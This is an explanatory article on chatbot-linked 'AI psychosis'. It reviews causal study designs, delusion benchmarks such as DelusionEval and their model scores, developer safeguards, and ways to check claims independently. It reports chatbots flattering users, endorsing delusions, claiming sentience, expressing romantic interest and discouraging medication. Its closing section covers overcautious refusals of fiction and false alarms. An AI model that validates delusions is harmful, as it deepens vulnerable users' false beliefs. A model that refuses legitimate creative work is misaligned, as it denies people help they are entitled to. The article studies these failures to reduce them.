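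Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's vulnerabilities and habits interact with the chatbot's tendencies to agree and make things up. These factors can reinforce one another. For example, someone short of sleep may be less able to judge an agreeable reply, and an exciting conversation may then keep them awake for another night. The researchers describe their proposed mechanism as provisional.

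Some people in the published cases, including Brooks and Ms. A, the patient looking for her dead brother, had no known history of psychosis. This does not show that a chatbot can make anyone psychotic, because no one has a history of psychosis before their first episode, and a person may have an inherited vulnerability without knowing it. News reports may also leave out relatives' illnesses and other medical information.

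### What would separate cause from coincidence

Very little research addresses the question directly. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, found 119 studies of possible harms, only seven of them mainly about AI psychosis. *The Parallel Consultation*, another review, concludes that existing reports can suggest how chatbots might reinforce delusions but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

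A simple improvement would be for clinicians to ask every psychiatric patient about chatbot use, even when it seems irrelevant. Both Sheffield and Shah and Morrin recommend asking. If staff recorded the answers the same way for everyone, researchers could compare patients who used chatbots heavily with similar patients who did not. This would correct the largest fault in the hospital counts, though it would not show whether the symptoms or the heavy use came first.

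To learn whether chatbot use rises before or after symptoms begin, researchers could follow people who are still well. They would measure symptoms and sleep every few weeks and take chatbot use from the logs, since people may misremember it. If use often rose before the earliest symptoms, it would be less likely that the symptoms caused the increase. If late-night conversations cause lost sleep and lost sleep causes psychosis, comparing only people who sleep equally well would hide part of the chatbot's effect.

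To have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% increase in first episodes of psychosis in the general population, researchers would need to follow about 295,000 heavy chatbot users and 295,000 light users for a year. They could use much smaller groups if they recruited people who already had early symptoms. If 10% of the light users in that study developed psychosis within a year, about 700 people in each group would be enough to detect the same relative increase. But the result would apply only to people who were already vulnerable.

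Researchers could use dated chat logs and a careful medical history to check whether a patient's sleep or behaviour had changed before the delusion first appeared in the chat. López González describes interest in these logs at the University of California, San Francisco, where doctors treated Ms. A, in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*.

Sudden changes to a product offer another way to test whether a chatbot causes psychosis. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, on a date that did not depend on any user's illness. If a sycophantic model was causing psychosis, hospital admissions should have fallen after that among its users compared with users of other chatbots. To check, a company would have to link its usage data with health records, with people's consent. OpenAI also soon restored GPT-4o, which would make this particular change hard to use.

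A randomised trial would give the clearest answer. A company could randomly give some users a less sycophantic version of its chatbot, keep the rest on the current one, and compare how many in each group developed delusions over the following months. This would avoid exposing vulnerable people to a more flattering chatbot than the current one.

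## What interrupts the process

Developers have changed their chatbots without waiting for such a trial. They mostly judge the changes by what the chatbots write, so there is good evidence that some models now encourage delusions less than GPT-4o did, but very little on whether fewer people develop them. Besides agreeable replies, a delusional spiral usually requires a long conversation, a user who hears little from anyone else, and a belief that nobody tests. Remedies can address any of these factors.

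### Tests for validating delusions

Researchers test whether a model goes along with delusions by giving it messages from a user who has them, often an invented one, and scoring its replies. In Spiral-Bench, which Sam Paech published in 2025, models have simulated conversations and another model scores them on nine kinds of behaviour. Psychosis-bench, from the same year, is also fully simulated. Moore and colleagues report that every model in Spiral-Bench reinforced delusions and that many models in psychosis-bench confirmed them. But an invented user's delusions may be easier to recognise than those of a real user, whose story has grown out of months of private detail.

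DelusionEval, which Moore and colleagues published in August 2026, uses real conversations from 18 of the people whose chat logs the team had already studied. The researchers cut the logs into passages of up to 20 messages and searched for ones in which the original chatbot clearly showed one of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion, claiming to be sentient or discouraging self-harm. Eight team members checked the passages by hand and kept 589.

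The researchers then replay each passage to the model they are testing. The model reads the user's first message and writes a reply, which GPT-5.1 scores from 0 to 10 for the behaviour in question. The researchers replace that reply with the original chatbot's and show the model the user's next message. Every model therefore faces the same conversation, but its replies cannot change what the user says next. A sceptical first reply might have stopped a real user, but the user in the test carries on as if the chatbot had flattered them.

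GPT-5.1 agreed with the majority of human raters about 80% of the time on messages they had labelled earlier. Its agreement after correcting for chance was 0.51, where 1 is perfect, so small differences between models mean little.

The team tested 16 models. The table gives the percentage of replies that showed three of the behaviours. Each column uses a different set of passages.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
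|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4 | 90.8 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4o, run again | 36.7 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 21.1 | 70.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9 | 10.7 | 52.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 31.1 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 59.2 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61.9 | 51.2 | 33.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 71.9 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 10.7 | 5.7 |

The first row is a misleading baseline because the researchers chose most of these passages for the original chatbot's bad behaviour, so almost any second attempt will look better. GPT-4o had written about 64% of the original replies. When the researchers ran it again, it averaged 50.3% across the four behaviours they class as delusional, compared with 86.2% in the original transcripts. GPT-5.4 averaged 15.6%. About half of the apparent improvement from the transcripts to GPT-5.4 therefore also appears with the older GPT-4o.

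The fall from 50.3% to 15.6% is a better estimate of progress, and it is still large. But the replays leave out ChatGPT's stored memory and standing instructions, which may have made the original replies worse. If so, the test underestimates how often people encounter this behaviour in the app.

Newer models were not always better. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, which averaged 32.3% on the delusional behaviours, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite endorsed delusions more often than GPT-4o. Larger models did not reliably do better than smaller ones. Giving GPT-5.4 more time to reason before answering produced only small reductions, which could be due to chance.

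A single score is not enough to judge a model. Qwen3.5-9B seldom endorsed a delusion, but it hardly ever discouraged self-harm, while GPT-5.4 did so in 70% of its replies to the same messages. The ideal rate is probably below 100%, because not every message in those passages calls for a warning. Models did not usually get low scores for harmful behaviour by refusing to answer, since an automatic classifier labelled 88% of all replies as normal answers and only 5% as refusals.

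Moore and colleagues caution that a good result does not mean a model is clinically safe. Eighteen people cannot represent everyone who might be harmed, and the test includes no ordinary conversations, so it cannot show whether a model has become too suspicious. OpenAI and Google, whose models the team tested, helped fund the work.

### What developers have changed

In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, with help from more than 170 clinicians. It also revised its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, to make clear that the models should not affirm ungrounded beliefs that may be connected with distress. OpenAI estimated that in difficult mental health conversations, the new version's replies fell short of the company's guidelines 65% less often than the August version's did.

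The new model did better than older ones in two tests on difficult conversations. OpenAI's automated grader accepted 92% of its replies, compared with 27% of those from the earlier GPT-5. Clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o. This improvement is much smaller, but the two results don't contradict each other because they involve different older models. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. A high automated score means a model's replies follow OpenAI's guidelines, but some psychiatrists might still object to them.

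OpenAI now includes such a test in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. The test covers isolated delusions, psychosis and mania, and OpenAI built it from cases that its models were getting wrong. According to the GPT-5.1 card, the hardest test conversations are typically very long and already contain bad replies from earlier models.

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 Thinking, which reasons before it answers, stayed within the company's policies in 68.4% of these cases, and its successor, GPT-5.2 Thinking, did so in 91.5%. The faster Instant versions improved from 88.3% to 99.5%. Most everyday conversations are much easier, so these figures do not measure how often ChatGPT goes wrong in ordinary use.

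OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra did as well as or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all safety evaluations. It also warns against comparing scores from different cards, because the tests and graders change. The published results show each model improving on the one before it, but they therefore cannot be combined into a single measure of progress since October 2025.

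Anthropic has approached the problem partly by addressing sycophancy, which its account of how it protects users' well-being covers alongside suicide and self-harm. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic study of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Many of the documented delusions have a spiritual theme, so the overall figure understates sycophancy where it could do the most harm. Some of the 38% may be harmless, though, since respect for a person's faith can look like unwillingness to disagree.

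Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, lists dedicated mental health tests for self-harm and disordered eating but none for delusions. When Anthropic tested how useful the model was to biologists, it found that the model "extends whatever framing the user supplies rather than challenging it". A biologist with a poorly chosen question may lose a few weeks as a result, but Stein-Erik Soelberg, who asked a chatbot what was hidden in a restaurant receipt, needed it to question whether anything was hidden there.

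Developers and users can also add instructions, such as the one to argue truthfully that made GPT-4o much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories.

### Legal demands

Some of the pressure on developers comes from governments. Moore and colleagues report that 42 US states demanded in December 2025 that AI companies protect users from sycophancy and "delusional outputs". The states' attorneys general made the demand in a letter, which does not have the force of law. Diel and colleagues note that several states have passed laws restricting the use of AI for mental health. Such laws might do little for someone like Allan Brooks, who was not looking for therapy when he asked ChatGPT about pi.

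Delusional outputs are hard to define in a rule because the same sentence, such as "I am awake, and you woke me," could strengthen a delusion in one conversation and be a line from a play in another. Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) reports proposals from Moore's team that depend less on the wording of single replies. The team wants companies to disclose more about how they tune their models for safety. It also wants standards for flagging sensitive conversations and clear rules on what a company must do when a user seems likely to harm themselves or someone else.

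### Breaks, memory and fresh sessions

Shorter conversations might reduce the harm done by a chatbot's imperfect replies. In 2025 OpenAI added reminders to take a break during long sessions and began moving sensitive conversations to safer models. It did not report the effect of each measure separately. A reminder might have led Brooks to stop for the night, or he might have dismissed it.

The evidence for limiting conversation length is indirect. In DelusionEval, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies when it had only the selected passage, and in 41.1% when the researchers added the 350 messages that came before. Not every conversation had 350 earlier messages, so the two figures come partly from different conversations. A limit could also help regardless of how the model behaves, because a service that closed at midnight would give people like Brooks one less reason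 to stay awake.

Starting a new session removes the earlier replies from the context, unless stored memory brings the story back. Someone who wants a second opinion can avoid this by switching memory off or using a chatbot with no record of the story. The text they paste in also affects the answer, as Gemini's opposite responses to Brooks's theory suggest. If that text includes the first chatbot's praise, the second may continue it.

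A fresh session also removes warning signs. "How long can a person go without sleep?" is an innocent question by itself, but a worrying one after a week of messages about a secret mission. Some of the safer models that Nicholls and colleagues tested intervened more firmly when they had the longer history. OpenAI's "safety context" safeguard combines warning signs from separate conversations, and OpenAI used it in tests of how GPT-6 Astra handles self-harm and violence. A chatbot's memory could perhaps exclude an invented theory but keep the fact that the user had stopped sleeping. For now this is only a possibility, and memory controls, session limits and fresh sessions still need trials that measure what users believe afterwards.

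### Responding to the person

A user who ends a conversation with a chatbot may still have no one else to talk to. Relatives and clinicians can talk with the user, but they have to respond to someone who is frightened or elated about something that is not happening. One approach is to take the feeling seriously without accepting the user's explanation for it.

OpenAI published a sample reply that attempts this, addressed to a user who says aircraft are targeting them, stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. The reply first acknowledges that the user is scared and under stress. It then says plainly that no aircraft or outside force can steal or insert thoughts, but does not argue about what the user saw in the sky. It suggests breathing slowly and naming five things they can see, then talking to a doctor, a mental health professional or someone they trust.

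The ending is more questionable. The reply closes with an invitation to keep talking and a question about which part feels most frightening. This could keep someone company until help arrives, but it also prolongs the conversation and encourages more detail about the delusion. It might be better to end by asking whom the user could phone now.

A relative can separate the feeling from the claim in the same way. The sister of the woman who thinks her dead father is switching off a street lamp might say, "You must miss him so much, and you've hardly slept. Can I stay tonight?" This lets her respond to the grief without agreeing or arguing about the lamp. Once the woman has slept, they could watch the lamp together and count how often it goes off when nobody is thinking about her father.

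Clinicians can help only if they know about the chatbot. Asking whether a patient uses AI is a start, but it would be more useful to ask how long the conversations last, whether they happen at night, and what the chatbot has told the patient about their illness and medication. The man who became manic after taking psilocybin refused an antipsychotic partly because of ChatGPT's advice. Diel and colleagues found concern in the literature that conflicting advice from a chatbot could damage a patient's relationship with their therapist.

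Patients may be more willing to discuss their chatbot use if the clinician does not sound accusing. Some have good reasons for using a chatbot, such as company or information about their illness, and they may not mention it again if the clinician begins by telling them to delete it.

### What makes a check independent

Even a kind and well-informed relative may be unable to tell whether a theory is right. As the simulations suggested, facts from outside the conversation can protect against false certainty, but they have to be truly independent of it. A mathematical discovery from July 2026 illustrates this kind of check.

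Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, was false. He had found a counterexample with Claude Fable 5. A stranger who received this news by email might have thought of Brooks, who also wrote to experts about a mathematical breakthrough made with a chatbot. But Alpöge's readers could check the counterexample themselves, without having to trust him or Claude.

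The conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches space around each point. If it is never zero, points that are close enough together always end up in different places. The conjecture held that if it is the same non-zero number everywhere, another map of this kind can undo the first, so that no two points end up in the same place, however far apart they start. Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, gives Alpöge's map, which turns three numbers into three others:

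F(x, y, z) = ( z(1 + xy)³ + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

Simple but tedious calculus confirms that its determinant is −2 everywhere. Yet the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, the last output is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, and the other two take a line of arithmetic each. This collision disproves the conjecture for three numbers, and the counterexample extends easily to more than three. The case of two numbers is still open.

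Terence Tao, who had looked at Brooks's material for the *New York Times*, explained the counterexample in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. He described checking it as "an extremely quick verification", although the map would have been very hard to find by random search because more than a thousand terms have to cancel. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* using Isabelle, a program that verifies each step of a proof. Their entry is dated 20 July, the day of the announcement, and others published checks using another program, Lean, that same day.

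Brooks's theory that numbers "emerge" over time contained nothing mathematicians could calculate. His claim to have broken standard encryption was precise enough to test, but he relied on ChatGPT to test it. Experts have little time for letters from strangers, so they are much more likely to answer a claim they can check in ten minutes.

A check on a belief is informative if it would probably have given a different result had the belief been false. If a chatbot praised 95% of real discoveries and 90% of imaginary ones, its praise would, by Bayes's rule, multiply the odds that a discovery is real by 95/90, or about 1.06. Asking again would add even less, because the second answer would come from the same model and the same conversation. The more than 50 reassurances Brooks received were therefore only slightly stronger evidence than a single one would have been.

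Soelberg made the same mistake when he asked ChatGPT to assess his mental state. It produced a "cognitive profile" that put his risk of delusion close to zero, according to eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds*. ChatGPT had only his messages and its own replies to work from, and could not observe how he slept or behaved.

Asking a stricter model in a fresh session is a better check, but not a decisive one. If the model approved 60% of real discoveries and 5% of imaginary ones, its approval would multiply the odds that a discovery was real by 12. If only one such discovery in a thousand were real, an approved one would still have only about a 1.2% chance of being real. The arithmetic with Alpöge's two points leaves no comparable doubt, because an admirer and a sceptic would get the same result.

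A chatbot can also wrongly doubt a true claim. A couple of days after someone found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, Cook asked Claude what mathematicians had believed before the discovery. Claude replied that "no counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture has been found" and asked for a source. Its training data presumably did not include the news. A chatbot's scepticism is therefore a reason to investigate a claim further, but it does not refute the claim. Chatbots may be more useful for designing a test of a theory than for judging whether the theory is true. A user could ask the chatbot what result would prove the theory wrong, then have someone who has not read the conversation carry out the test.

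### The costs of intervening

Safeguards also affect people who are in no danger. OpenAI says its system has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of the rare conversations that signal an emergency. Because these conversations are so rare, most of its flags could be false alarms. That might be acceptable if the only consequence is a more careful reply, but not if the company calls the police. Detection also requires software to examine private conversations for signs of illness, and the Stanford researchers acknowledge that privacy concerns could be an obstacle.

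A chatbot that avoids flattery may become cold. Anthropic, for example, found a slight rise in "wet blanket" replies from Claude Sonnet 5. But a model can become more cautious without becoming more disapproving. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than earlier models while refusing fewer harmless ones and adding fewer judgmental caveats.

Lonely users may lose something they depend on. OpenAI trains its models to encourage friendships outside the chat, and one of its sample replies to a user who prefers AI to people reads, "I'm here to add to the good things people give you, not replace them." That is sensible advice for someone who has neglected their friends, but someone with no friends to return to may hear only rejection. The grief that followed GPT-4o's withdrawal suggests that removing a familiar chatbot overnight can cause distress, even when the user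 would be better off without it in the long run.

Caution can also hinder real discoveries. A chatbot that assumed anyone claiming to have settled a famous conjecture was delusional would have misjudged Alpöge. A chatbot could instead help the user state the claim precisely and find a way to test it, which would be useful whether or not the claim was true.

Fiction is harder to protect from mistaken refusals. In DelusionEval, models refused most often in passages about awakening, emergence and similar themes, where the classifier counted 18.4% of replies as refusals. Caution was reasonable because the people in those conversations had come to harm, but a novelist writing about a machine that becomes conscious might send similar messages. A chatbot could ask whether the user is writing fiction, but it would have to ask again later because the answer can change. The participant in the chat-log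 study who fell in love with a character from a screenplay could truthfully have answered yes at the beginning.
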